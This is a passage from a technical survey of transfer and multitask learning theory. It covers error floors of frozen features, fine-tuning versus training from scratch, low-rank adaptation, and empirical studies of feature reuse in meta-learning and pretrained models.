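A pretraining mix can also include occasional extreme tasks. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) studied heavy-tailed mixes, in which tasks far from the centre are rare but much more common than under a Gaussian. They assume that a well-trained network combines the prompt with what it learned about the pretraining mix according to Bayes' rule. If π(w) is the pretraining density at the true task w, the error in identifying that task from n₂ examples is then at most of order log(1/π(w))/n₂, plus a term that hardly depends on the mix.

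Because the dependence on rarity is logarithmic, even a very rare task may not need many more examples. Making a task a million times less likely adds only 14 to log(1/π(w)). In one dimension, for a task at distance 10 from the centre, the leading term is about 9/n₂ for a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and of order 100/n₂ for a Gaussian. This penalty for rarity is much milder than dividing by λ_k, but it assumes that pretraining has already succeeded. A second theorem bounds the gap between the network's error on the pretraining tasks and its error on new ones. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pretraining tasks and is larger for heavier tails.

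Their experiments show both effects. They trained transformers on prompts of 64 regression examples, using task distributions with equal variance but different tails, and then moved the centre of the test tasks away from zero. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the lighter-tailed distributions had the lowest error for small shifts and the heavier-tailed ones for large shifts. With few pretraining tasks, the heavier-tailed distributions lost this advantage. Adding rare tasks therefore improves robustness only if there are enough tasks in total.

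### New combinations and new regions

A target may also combine features that no single pretraining task combined, such as shape and colour when each pretraining task used only one of the two. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained on tasks from several perpendicular subspaces, each task using only one. They prove that the best linear-attention model can still learn any task in the combined span. As the pretraining and test prompts grow longer, its error approaches the label noise, σ², even on combinations that have zero probability in pretraining.

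Longer prompts do not help with the part of a task that lies outside the span of the source tasks. If the test subspace has q dimensions and is tilted out of that span by an angle θ, the error approaches q·sin²θ + σ² as the prompt grows, so a tilt of 30 degrees loses a quarter of the signal. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a GPT-2 model on these tasks.

With unlimited prompts, how often pretraining used a direction doesn't affect whether the network eventually learns it, as long as pretraining used it at all, but it does affect how quickly. In a mix of two overlapping subspaces, the shared directions have twice the average strength of the others. In an approximate analysis of gradient descent, the model learns the shared directions first, and the others stay near their starting values until the shared ones are almost fully learned. Stopping training early could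 therefore leave out rarely used features that the network would have learned later.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of 50 examples. Each task was a ten-dimensional coefficient vector of length 1. The researchers limited pretraining to tasks within a maximum angle of a fixed central direction, varied that angle from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested the models on the whole sphere.

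Networks pretrained with a maximum angle of up to about 120 degrees did well only on tasks in the region they had trained on. Above that angle, they did well across the whole sphere, even though pretraining still left part of it out. With label noise of variance 0.25, this change occurred at about 135 degrees. The specialised networks beat ordinary least squares in their own region when prompts were short, much as source weighting does for familiar targets.

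Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks each to see how the number of tasks affects this. Models trained on too few tasks fitted the pretraining tasks but failed on new ones. Models trained on more tasks from a narrow region learned new tasks inside that region but not outside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide region did well on both kinds of new task. More tasks of the same kind therefore could not replace different ones.

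These results also conflict with the assumption that transformers follow Bayes' rule with their pretraining mix as the prior. A predictor that followed the rule exactly would give zero probability to any task outside the region, however many examples the prompt contained. Networks trained with a maximum angle of 45 degrees or more did better than such a predictor on tasks nearly opposite the centre.

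The covariance ratio fails here too. With a maximum angle of 15 degrees, about 95% of the average squared weight lies along the central direction. A task pointing the opposite way uses the same direction with the sign reversed, so ω is close to 1, which predicts no difficulty. In the linear-attention model of Kwon and colleagues, reversing every label in the prompt reverses the prediction, so that model would do equally well on both tasks. The specialised transformers failed on the opposite task because they had learned the usual sign of the weights as well as their size, and a covariance doesn't capture the sign.

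## When tasks share features only approximately

In most of the mismatches so far, we still assumed that the target is a combination of the shared features, even if the source tasks rarely use them. Chua, Lei and Lee doubt that this holds between distant domains, such as ImageNet photographs and medical images. If each task needs features that are only close to the common ones, more source data cannot make the common features exactly right for the target.

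### The error floor of frozen features

Suppose a part of the target's coefficient vector, of length a, lies outside the shared subspace. The earlier formula for errors in the learned subspace applies here too. With k frozen features and isotropic Gaussian inputs, the expected excess risk is

a² + (σ² + a²)·k/(n₂ − k − 1).

But more source data no longer reduces *a*, which stays the same even if the source stage finds the shared subspace exactly. More target data shrinks only the second term, so the risk never falls below *a*².

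The table compares this with least squares on the target alone, for d = 1,000, k = 10, σ² = 1 and a² = 0.1.

| Target examples n₂ | Frozen features | Target alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.224 | no unique solution |
| 2,000 | 0.106 | 1.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.111 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

Freezing is far better when labels are scarce, and from about 10,900 examples onwards it causes negative transfer.

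Better use of the source data cannot, in general, remove the problem. In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning with Linear and One-hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020) study one source task and one target. They let Δ² be the largest possible excess risk from using the source coefficients unchanged on the target. They prove that, even with unlimited source data, the worst-case excess risk of any method is at least a small constant times the smaller of Δ² and σ²d/n₂. Their result allows the source and target to differ in any direction, so a learner can do better only if the difference has some structure, such as involving few directions.

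### Freezing, fine-tuning and training from scratch

The usual alternative to freezing is fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on the target data, starting from their pretrained values. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) work out exactly when each approach helps in a deep linear network, which has several layers but computes only linear functions. The network first learns one source task from unlimited data. The source and target coefficient vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle θ.

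If training starts from very small weights, the network's features collapse onto a single direction, that of the source coefficients. Freezing these features gives the formula above with k = 1 and a² = sin²θ.

The effect of fine-tuning follows from what happens in directions the target data do not reach:

1. With n₂ < d, the examples determine the coefficients along only n₂ of the d directions. Training leaves the rest at their starting values.
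2. A network trained from scratch starts near zero. In the undetermined directions it misses, on average, a share 1 − n₂/d of the target's squared length, which is 1.
3. A fine-tuned network starts at the source coefficients. Their squared distance from the target is 2 − 2cos θ, so the error is (1 − n₂/d)(2 − 2cos θ).

Label noise adds the same error in both cases, so fine-tuning beats training from scratch when n₂ < d and cos θ > ½ (an angle below 60 degrees). With more than d examples, the solution is unique and the starting point makes no difference.

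The table gives the errors for d = 1,000 without label noise.

| Angle | n₂ | Frozen | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 100 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 45° | 500 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 900 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 75° | 100 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| 75° | 500 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 75° | 900 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At 45 degrees, freezing is slightly better than fine-tuning with 100 examples but much worse with 500. At 75 degrees, training from scratch is best throughout, and fine-tuning with 100 examples is worse than always predicting zero.

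Without noise, freezing does worse than training from scratch once n₂/d exceeds cos²θ, the share of the target's signal that the source feature captures. With noise, there can be more than one crossover. For σ² = 0.04, an angle of 45 degrees and d = 1,000, freezing does worse between about 550 and 910 target examples, better from there up to 1,080, and worse beyond that. It does better in the middle range because unregularised training from scratch has a very large error when n₂ is close to d. This happens even at 90 degrees, where the source feature captures none of the target's signal. Tahir and colleagues show in simulations that weight decay on the scratch model removes this effect. With ample target data, weight decay on the frozen head only raises the error above sin²θ.

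The model is an extreme case, with one source task and one surviving feature. But Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern for frozen features in two-layer ReLU networks when the source task lacked some of the hidden units that the target needed. They could also avoid negative transfer by pretraining in a way that kept the features from collapsing completely.

### Choosing a starting point for fine-tuning

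With many source tasks, the source stage can look for weights that are easy to fine-tune. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) analyse one such method, AdaptRep, in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*. They modelled it on MAML, a popular meta-learning algorithm that seeks initial weights that can be adapted to each task with a little training.

In the linear case, task t has the coefficient vector Bw_t + δ_t, where δ_t is the task's own deviation from the shared subspace and has length at most about δ₀. The source stage chooses B so that every source task fits well after a small change of its own. The target stage then fits a head and another small change. If all tasks have the same input covariance Σ and source data are unlimited, the target's excess risk is at most of order

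**σ²k/n₂ + σδ₀√(tr Σ/n₂)**, or σ²d/n₂ if that is smaller.

Both expressions go to zero as n₂ grows, so there is no floor. With limited source data, the source stage sometimes leaves an extra term, but the σ²d/n₂ alternative is always available.

The improvement is smaller than it looks when inputs are isotropic. Then tr Σ = d, and σδ₀√(d/n₂) is the geometric mean of δ₀², the largest floor that freezing the correct subspace could leave, and σ²d/n₂, the error from learning alone. A geometric mean lies between the two values, so the bound never improves on the better of freezing and learning alone. For δ₀² = 0.1, σ² = 1, d = 1,000 and n₂ = 5,000, the floor is 0.1, the fine-tuning bound is 0.14 and the error from learning alone is 0.2. Fine-tuning here offers a single procedure that works reasonably well for any amount of target data.

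A larger gain needs either unequal input variances or a source stage that would otherwise freeze the wrong subspace. Chua and colleagues construct a family of tasks with both:

- **Inputs.** The inputs have variance 1 along k directions and a small variance v along the other d − k.
- **Shared part.** All tasks use the same k-dimensional subspace, which lies among the low-variance directions. Large coefficients make up for the low variance, so this part contributes ½ to the variance of the labels.
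- **Task-specific part.** Each task also has a random coefficient vector of length 1 in the high-variance directions, which contributes 1.

A frozen representation with k features minimizes source error by keeping the high-variance directions. It therefore discards the shared subspace, even with unlimited source tasks and data, and the learner has to find that subspace again from the target examples. Chua and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk is then of order σ²d/n₂, as if there had been no source tasks. Fine-tuning on the target task cannot fix this, because their lower bound covers any method that starts from the high-variance directions. AdaptRep treats the high-variance part as a deviation and recovers the shared part. With d = 1,000, k = 10, v = 0.01, σ² = 1 and n₂ = 2,000, its bound is about 0.10, compared with 0.5 for the frozen representation, ignoring constants.

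The comparison depends on allowing the frozen representation only k features. The task-specific parts all lie in the same k high-variance directions, so all the coefficient vectors lie in one subspace of 2k dimensions. A frozen representation with 2k features would capture all of them, with an estimation error of 2kσ²/n₂, or 0.01 in the same example. The construction is better evidence against choosing too few features than against freezing them.

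Chua and colleagues confirmed the separation in a simulation with two shared features and proved a similar one for ReLU networks. But their linear theorem requires many more than d target examples, so it covers target tasks that have enough data to be learned without transfer. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning would work with a handful of examples.

### Similar subspaces and a few arbitrary tasks

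AdaptRep also needs to know roughly how far the tasks deviate. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) gives two methods that do not need this knowledge and allow some tasks to be completely unrelated. Each ordinary task has its own k-dimensional subspace, whose largest angle to a common central subspace has sine at most h. A fraction ε of the T tasks are outliers, whose data can be anything. The aim is to learn all the ordinary tasks, each from n₁ examples, without knowing in advance which they are.

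One method fits all the tasks together and penalises the distance between each task's subspace and a common centre. The other is a spectral method, which needs much less computation. The table gives bounds on the length of the error in a task's coefficients, omitting logarithms and constants. The bounds assume coefficient vectors of length about 1. For isotropic inputs, the excess risk is the squared length of the error.

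| Method | Error without outliers | Added by outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised fit | k√(d/(n₁T)) + k/√n₁ + √k·h | εk^(3/2)·√(d/n₁) |
| Spectral | √(kd/(n₁T)) + √(k/n₁) + h | √(εk) |
| Best possible | √(kd/(n₁T)) + √(k/n₁) + h | εk/√n₁ |

Every entry is at most √(d/n₁), the error from learning the task alone. Without outliers, the spectral method is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Its h term is also smaller than AdaptRep's corresponding term, √(kh)·(d/n₁)^(1/4), whenever sharing helps.

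With d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100 and n₁ = 10,000, the error bound is 0.32 for learning each task alone and 0.13 + h for the spectral method. Sharing therefore helps if h is below about 0.18, an angle of about 11 degrees. One outlier among the 100 tasks adds 0.32 to the spectral bound, which cancels the guaranteed benefit. The penalised fit tolerates outliers better but needs more tasks. With 10,000 tasks, 1% outliers and h = 0, its bound is 0.23. The outlier term in the lower bound is only 0.001 in that case, so it remains unclear how much harm outliers must do.

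The upper limit of √(d/n₁) comes from a second step that guards against negative transfer. After the joint fit, the learner refits each task on its own data, with a penalty for moving away from the joint estimate. Tian and colleagues set the penalty just high enough to keep the refit close to a good joint estimate despite label noise. If the joint estimate is wrong by more than noise could explain, the refit overrides it. This step also protects outlier tasks that follow a linear model of their own.

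The guarantee of doing "no worse than learning alone" holds only up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so an individual task can still do somewhat worse. Each task must also have more than about d examples. This makes sense because fewer examples would not be enough to reliably detect a bad joint estimate.

### When nobody knows which tasks are related

Tian and colleagues can ignore the outlier tasks because there are few of them. The problem is much harder when most tasks are unhelpful and only a few are useful. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) prove in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that data alone may not be enough to find the useful ones.

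The setting looks favourable because all tasks are classification tasks with the same best classifier, which is a stronger condition than sharing features. The tasks differ only in which inputs they contain and how noisy their labels are. A number β between 0 and 1 describes the noise, with β = 1 the easiest case. The best achievable excess risk from m examples of a single task is of order m^(−1/(2−β)), which ranges from 1/√m at β = 0 to 1/m at β = 1.

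A learner that knew how closely each task was related to the target could do better as the number of tasks grew. But if β < 1, a learner without that knowledge and with n examples per task cannot guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/(2−β)), however many tasks there are.

A small example with illustrative numbers shows why. The only unknown is whether one particular input has the label 1 or −1. Each task has two examples.

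- Ten good tasks contain only this input, always with its correct label.
- In 100,000 noisy tasks, the input makes up 10% of examples, and its label is correct 50.1% of the time.

By chance, about 251 noisy tasks will show the input twice with the correct label, and about 249 will show it twice with the wrong one. Each count varies by about 16. The good tasks add ten to the correct count, a difference that random variation easily hides. Pooling all the examples also fails, because the correct label leads by about 60 on average among some 20,000 labels, but that lead varies by about 140. Someone who knew which ten tasks were good could get the answer from a single example.

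Hanneke and Kpotufe also identify cases without this difficulty. If β = 1, pooling all the data is nearly optimal. If at least a fixed fraction of the tasks are close to the target, some method can use them without knowing which they are. At any noise level, a ranking of the tasks by how close they are to the target is enough. A simple procedure then chooses how many of the closest tasks to use, and the best choice may exclude some tasks even though all share the same classifier. Experts can sometimes supply a rough ranking, for example when tasks drift slowly over time and recent ones are closest.

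The original proof required fewer than 2/β − 1 examples per task, which left open whether a learner could identify the useful tasks if each task had more examples. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, show that the impossibility holds for any number of examples per task, provided that the number of tasks grows exponentially with that number. With 1,000 examples per task, no real collection would have enough tasks to meet this condition. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that a learner will fail to find the useful tasks in an ordinary collection.

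The no-free-lunch theorem also does not contradict the bounds for shared representations, which improve as T grows. Hanneke and Kpotufe explicitly exclude shared latent structure from their analysis. Du and colleagues assume that all tasks have equally noisy labels and that enough source tasks satisfy covariance dominance and cover the features. Those assumptions give the learner information about how the tasks are related, which it lacks in the no-free-lunch theorem.

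### Features with stable and unstable effects

Instead of sorting tasks into related and unrelated ones, a learner can sort the features. Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024), in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, do this by how much a feature's coefficient varies between source environments, such as photographs, sketches and paintings of the same objects. In their model, the coefficients in each environment are random draws, and features fall into three groups:

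- **Invariant features** have nearly the same coefficient everywhere.
- **Approximately shared features** have coefficients that vary moderately around a nonzero average.
- **Environmental features** have coefficients that vary widely around zero, so they predict the label within one environment but not on average.

The task covariance S cannot separate these groups, because it records only average squares. Suppose shape always has coefficient 1, colour has 0.5 in half the environments and 1.5 in the rest, and background has 1 in half and −1 in the rest. Their average squares are 1, 1.25 and 1. For a new environment with no labels, the best guesses are the average coefficients, which are 1, 1 and 0. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected squared errors from these guesses are 0, 0.25 and 1.

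Some earlier methods kept only invariant features, so they would discard colour in this example. Using colour with its average coefficient reduces the expected error from 1.25 to 0.25. Zhong and colleagues therefore train the source representation to keep both invariant and approximately shared features.

The target stage can still learn other features, but a penalty discourages predictions that the k retained features cannot reproduce. If D is the total number of features, the bound on the target's excess risk is of order

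σ·[√((D − k)/n₂) + √(k/n₂) + √(R/n₂)],

where R is the error left by the source stage. Zhong and colleagues present the removal of the floor as their main advance, since R now appears divided by n₂. The price is the first term, which grows with the number of environmental features. When D − k is much larger than n₂, the guarantee is weak, and a frozen representation with a small floor may well do better.

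In Zhong and colleagues' image experiments, a network that separated the groups did better than ordinary training on two of four datasets when tested on a new environment without target labels. They also found that stable features were usually enough when target labels were few, but a more diverse set did better when there were many.

### Corrections of low rank

The methods above let the target deviate in any direction, so the amount of data they need depends on d or D. Fine-tuning needs less data if the required change is simple. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change to a simple form by keeping a pretrained d-by-d weight matrix fixed and adding a correction of rank r, written as the product of a d-by-r and an r-by-d matrix.

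*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) drops the assumption of shared features and assumes instead that the best target weights equal the pretrained weights plus a correction of some rank r\*. The source tasks no longer appear in the analysis. Minimising the training error over corrections of rank r gives an excess risk of order rd/n₂, up to a logarithmic factor, if r is at least r\* and the risk rises quadratically as the correction moves away from the best one. Learning the full matrix would give an excess risk of about d²/n₂.

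Choosing too small a rank brings back an error floor, which in the linear case is half the sum of the squared singular values that the fitted correction leaves out. For example, if d = 512, n₂ = 10,000, and the true correction has eight singular values of 1, the predicted risk at rank 4, ignoring constant factors, is 2.20, of which 2.00 is the floor. The predicted risk falls to 0.41 at rank 8 but rises to 3.28 at rank 64 because the extra directions fit noise.

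Penalizing the sum of the singular values keeps the risk near r\*d/n₂ and avoids the increase in risk from choosing too large a rank. This conflicts with the paper's lower bound as written, under which every method has risk of at least order rd/n₂ for every r ≥ r\*. The two results agree if the lower bound applies only at r = r\*.

Arunan J also fine-tuned small language models on 500 examples. In all three settings, validation loss was higher at rank 128 than at the best smaller rank, and the difference was significant in two. Unstable training may explain part of this, since the learning rate was the same at every rank and one model's accuracy collapsed at rank 128.

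Learning a low-rank correction to the matrix takes less data than changing the whole matrix, but more than freezing it. Even a rank-one correction has about 2d free parameters, whereas a new head on k frozen features has only k. This theory gives no useful guarantee for a target task with a handful of examples.

### Corrections to a few features

A different simplification is to assume that the target uses only s of d known input features and that pretraining has already found most of them. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this case. In its network, each coefficient is the product of two weights, one in each layer, and fine-tuning trains both. The source and target need to use many of the same features, with the same signs, but their coefficient vectors need not lie in a common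 subspace.

When the two layers start almost balanced, fine-tuning behaves as if it chose, among all coefficient vectors that fit the target data, the one with the lowest total penalty:

- A feature that the pretrained model did not use costs the absolute value of its coefficient.
- A feature that it did use costs nothing if its coefficient keeps the same sign.
- Reversing the sign costs twice the absolute value of the new coefficient.

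To a first approximation, the sizes of the pretrained coefficients do not matter. A feature with a tiny pretrained weight is as easy to use as one with a large weight, whereas weight decay on a fixed representation heavily penalizes the use of features with small weights.

Let m be the number of target features that pretraining either missed or gave the wrong sign, and f₀ the number of irrelevant features that it used. Without label noise, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning recovers the target exactly from about

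**s + f₀ + m·log d**

examples, ignoring constants. Only the m features that still need finding incur the factor log d, which reflects the search among all d inputs. With d = 1,000, s = 50, m = 5 and f₀ = 0, the formula gives about 85 examples. Without any help from pretraining, m is 50 and it gives about 395. Freezing the pretrained set of features would leave a permanent error from any that were missing, whereas fine-tuning can add them. Unlike the theorem of Chua and colleagues, this one works with far fewer than d target examples.

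When labels are noisy, training must stop early, before the network starts using irrelevant features to fit the noise. The proof then adds the terms m² + m·f₀ to the number of examples required, though Declèves and colleagues believe a better analysis could remove them. They prove that the stopped network finds every relevant feature and adds no new irrelevant ones, but it may keep irrelevant features inherited from pretraining because using them incurs no penalty. The weighted Lasso, an explicit method, can remove these by putting a small penalty on inherited features as well, but it requires knowing which features the pretrained model used. The results assume independent Gaussian inputs and take the pretrained model as given, so they do not show how many source tasks are needed to find the right features.

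## What experiments on trained networks show

Good transfer has two possible explanations. The tasks may share a representation, so that features learned from the source tasks suit the target without further change. Or pretraining may only supply useful initial weights, so that training on the target still changes the features but starts close to a good solution. Freezing the features helps to separate these explanations, because frozen features are useful only if they already suit the target.

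The theory's own quantities are harder to test because λ_k and ν depend on the unknown true features, and c gives a guarantee only for linear features. None of the studies below measured λ_k, ν or c as the theory defines them, though some tracked related quantities.

### Feature reuse in meta-learning

MAML is designed to find useful initial weights. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether it works that way. They trained a small network, with four convolutional layers and a head, on miniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet categories. Each test task had five categories that were absent from training.

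| What adapts to the new task | Accuracy, one image per class | Accuracy, five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the head, after ordinary MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Only the head, during training as well (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing; similar labelled images decide the class (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Freezing every layer below the head during adaptation lowered MAML's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points. When those layers were free to adapt, they hardly changed. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their outputs before and after adaptation scored above 0.9, while the head's scored below 0.5. On these tasks, MAML worked mainly because its features were reusable.

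The NIL classifier's accuracy depended heavily on how the network had learned its features. With one image per class, features from ordinary classification training gave 39.7% accuracy, compared with 32.9% for an untrained network. Features from what Raghu and colleagues call multitask training gave only 26.5%. This last result doesn't contradict the theory, because the two-stage procedure gives every source task its own head, whereas this network used one head for all tasks. The same output therefore stood for different categories in different tasks.

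Two MAML networks trained from different random starting points also learned quite different features, with an average similarity of 0.51. The similarity measure ignores linear recombinations of the features, which the theory treats as harmless, so these can't explain the difference. The networks may still have shared the directions that mattered most for the tasks.

Later work found limits to feature reuse. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the layers below the head and leaves the head fixed, did better than both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks came from a different dataset than the training tasks. This is consistent with frozen features having an error floor.

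### Pretraining on the same kind of images as the test

In the usual few-shot benchmarks, the training and test categories differ but come from the same dataset. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured how much sharing a dataset helps by comparing pretraining on other categories from the target's dataset, pretraining on a different dataset, and no pretraining. They tested three few-shot architectures on eight datasets, including photographs, handwritten characters, musical scores and medical images.

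Pretraining on the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points on average, and pretraining on a different one raised it by 23.75. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the 9.66-point difference an optimistic bias. This applies only to someone who has no labelled data from the target's domain, which is the situation few-shot learning is often meant for. About 70% of the gain remained when the dataset changed, so much of what the networks learned was useful beyond one domain.

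The averages don't show the large differences between sources. The table gives accuracy on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with seven other datasets as the alternative sources of pretraining data.

| Test | Same dataset | Average of other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 characters, one example each | 62.3% | 43.4% |
| 20 characters, five examples each | 61.7% | 53.8% |

In the first test, pretraining on the worst alternative source gave accuracy about 27 points lower than pretraining on Omniglot itself. In the second, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, and the best alternative beat Omniglot by about 11 points. Whether source data comes from the same dataset as the target task is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will be useful.

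In their basic form, these architectures keep the pretrained weights fixed and compare the features of a new image with those of the labelled ones, so any gains must come from reusable features. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also tested a version that fine-tunes the network on the labelled target images. Gains in that version can come from good initial weights as well.

The experiments do not show which condition of the theory failed when transfer was poor. Changing the dataset changes both the inputs and the questions about them, so c and the use of features may change together. One result suggests the source labels were not essential. Pretraining on altered copies of unlabelled images gave an average gain of 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for labelled pretraining on a different dataset. The researchers also ranked possible sources by their similarity to the target before any pretraining.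 The source they chose did a median of 1.37 points worse than the best one. Their similarity measures serve a purpose like that of c but do not estimate it.

### Training with more diverse heads

Task diversity seems easier to influence than the choice of inputs, because the source heads are part of the network. The ICLR Blog Track explainer sorts the conditions of Du and colleagues by whether engineers can act on them, and places the length and diversity of the heads among those they can encourage during training. Covariance dominance is partly within their control, since preprocessing the inputs might enforce it, although normalising each dataset separately can damage the structure that tasks share.

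Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory*, ran the experiments the explainer recommends and tracked the condition number of the matrix of heads. When the matrix includes all the source heads, the condition number equals √(λ₁/λ_k), computed on the learned features. A value near 1 therefore means the heads use all directions about equally.

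During training, the condition number of the most recent heads rose under MAML but fell under Prototypical Networks. Prototypical Networks represent each class by the average features of its labelled images and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. These averages act as heads, and the training loss pushes the averages of different classes apart.

Bouniot and colleagues then added a penalty on the condition number and length of the heads. For Prototypical Networks, they instead rescaled every class average to length 1, which they prove is enough to keep the condition number low at the optimum. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks with five classes. TieredImageNet is a larger benchmark also drawn from ImageNet, and ResNet-12 is deeper than the four-layer network.

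| Method and network | miniImageNet, 1 image | miniImageNet, 5 images | tieredImageNet, 1 image | tieredImageNet, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, four layers | +1.22 | +1.96 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| MAML, ResNet-12 | +0.52 | +1.21 | +0.36 | −0.51 |
| Prototypical Networks, four layers | +0.76 | +2.03 | +2.10 | +0.23 |
| Joint multitask training, ResNet-12 | +5.39 | +0.35 | +3.79 | +0.37 |

Penalising the condition number usually improved accuracy, mostly by one or two points. In joint multitask training, where every source task has its own head as in the theory, the penalty helped much more with one image per class than with five. But normalising the features, an existing technique, did better than the penalty in three of the four multitask comparisons, so the gains may not depend on penalising the condition number directly.

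The theory also requires the true heads to be diverse, which a penalty cannot ensure because the true heads depend on the source tasks and not on how the engineer trains the network. A network can reduce the condition number of its learned heads by rescaling features. In the ripe-fruit example, the source heads are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) on shape and colour, so the condition number is 10. If the network multiplies the colour feature by 0.1 and the colour weights by 10, the heads become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the condition number falls to 1. Every prediction stays the same, and the source data still contain little information about colour.

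The penalty may nevertheless make training easier or prevent the network from relying too heavily on a few features. The results support it as regularisation, but they do not show that the source tasks covered the target better. Bouniot and colleagues also left the similarity of source and target inputs out of their main analysis, so the experiments provide little evidence about c.

### Weight directions that fine-tuning preserves

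Researchers can also look for shared structure in larger pretrained models by comparing their weights before and after fine-tuning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 vision models and 18 language models in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component responds to one direction of a layer's input and produces output along one direction. These directions are the component's singular vectors, and its singular value gives its strength.

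The leading singular vectors, those with the largest singular values, hardly changed during fine-tuning. They also seemed interchangeable between tasks. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model, on four tasks, including judging sentiment and whether a sentence is grammatical. They swapped the top 30 singular vectors between copies while keeping the singular values. Performance did not fall significantly overall and sometimes rose, whereas replacing the vectors with random ones clearly reduced it.

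This result may not be evidence for a shared representation, because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights. If fine-tuning barely moves the leading vectors, copies trained on different tasks still have nearly the same vectors, and exchanging them changes little. Yu and colleagues conclude that the vectors stayed stable mainly because the fine-tuning updates were small. In some cases with large updates, the vectors stayed stable because the updates pointed in nearly the same directions as the existing weights.

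A control with shuffled labels shows that small updates are not guaranteed. Training the same pretrained network on the same images rotated the singular vectors much more when the labels were shuffled than when they were correct. Real tasks were therefore more compatible with the pretrained weights than arbitrary tasks were. This could be because the real tasks needed the same features, or because a good solution lay close to the initial weights.

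Freezing the singular vectors gives a more direct test. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with twelve blocks of layers, by reweighting and recombining only the top 300 components of the feed-forward matrices in the last two blocks, and by training a new output layer for each task. The table compares average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

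| What fine-tuning changes | Trainable weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 184 million | 88.25 |
| Coefficients of 300 frozen components per matrix | 0.36 million | 86.73 |
| Mainly bias terms (BitFit) | 0.1 million | 86.20 |
| Low-rank corrections from the leading components (PiSSA) | 1.33 million | 89.83 |

The existing directions were therefore enough to get within 1.5 points of full fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence for reuse than stability alone, although the tasks had far more than a handful of examples. Adapting middle or trailing components instead of leading ones changed performance only modestly. Adapting deeper layers or more components helped more. Removing the leading directions quickly damages performance, so they matter for what the network already computes, but adaptation does not seem to depend on them in particular.

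After correcting for multiple comparisons, Yu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well a model preserved its singular vectors and how well it performed after fine-tuning. They suggest that differences in training methods hid any relationship, because a very low learning rate preserves the vectors even when the model adapts badly.

A smaller experiment used networks pretrained on between 1,000 and 50,000 images. The vectors of networks pretrained on more images moved less during later training. Every network made 200 passes through its data, so those with more images also took more training steps, which may explain part of the effect.

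### Common subspaces across many networks

If networks share directions only because they started from the same weights, the shared directions should disappear when networks start from different random weights. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for shared directions in more than 1,200 models, some trained from scratch and many fine-tuned from pretrained weights. For each layer of a given architecture, they pooled the weights of all models, subtracted an average, and found the directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. They then projected the weights of other models onto these directions and tested whether those models still worked.

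| Models used to find the subspace | Models tested | Original score | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B | Adapters for nine other tasks | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| About 500 vision transformers | Five other vision transformers | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch | Networks for other image tasks | 81.00% | 77.91% |

The first row shows overlap with reference answers, and the others show accuracy. All the adapters modify the same language model, so the high score in the first row could reflect their shared initial weights. The ResNet-50 result is better evidence of a more general pattern because those networks did not share pretrained weights, but it comes from only nine networks.

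Finding a useful subspace for the adapters took many source tasks. With 50 source adapters, the score on the nine other tasks was 55.8. It rose to 66.1 with 150 and 71.9 with 250, but another 200 adapters added only 0.4. Kaushik and colleagues prove that, if tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, the error in estimating a common subspace contains a term that falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks. They note that the theorem doesn't show that real networks have a low-dimensional subspace, which they treat as an empirical question.

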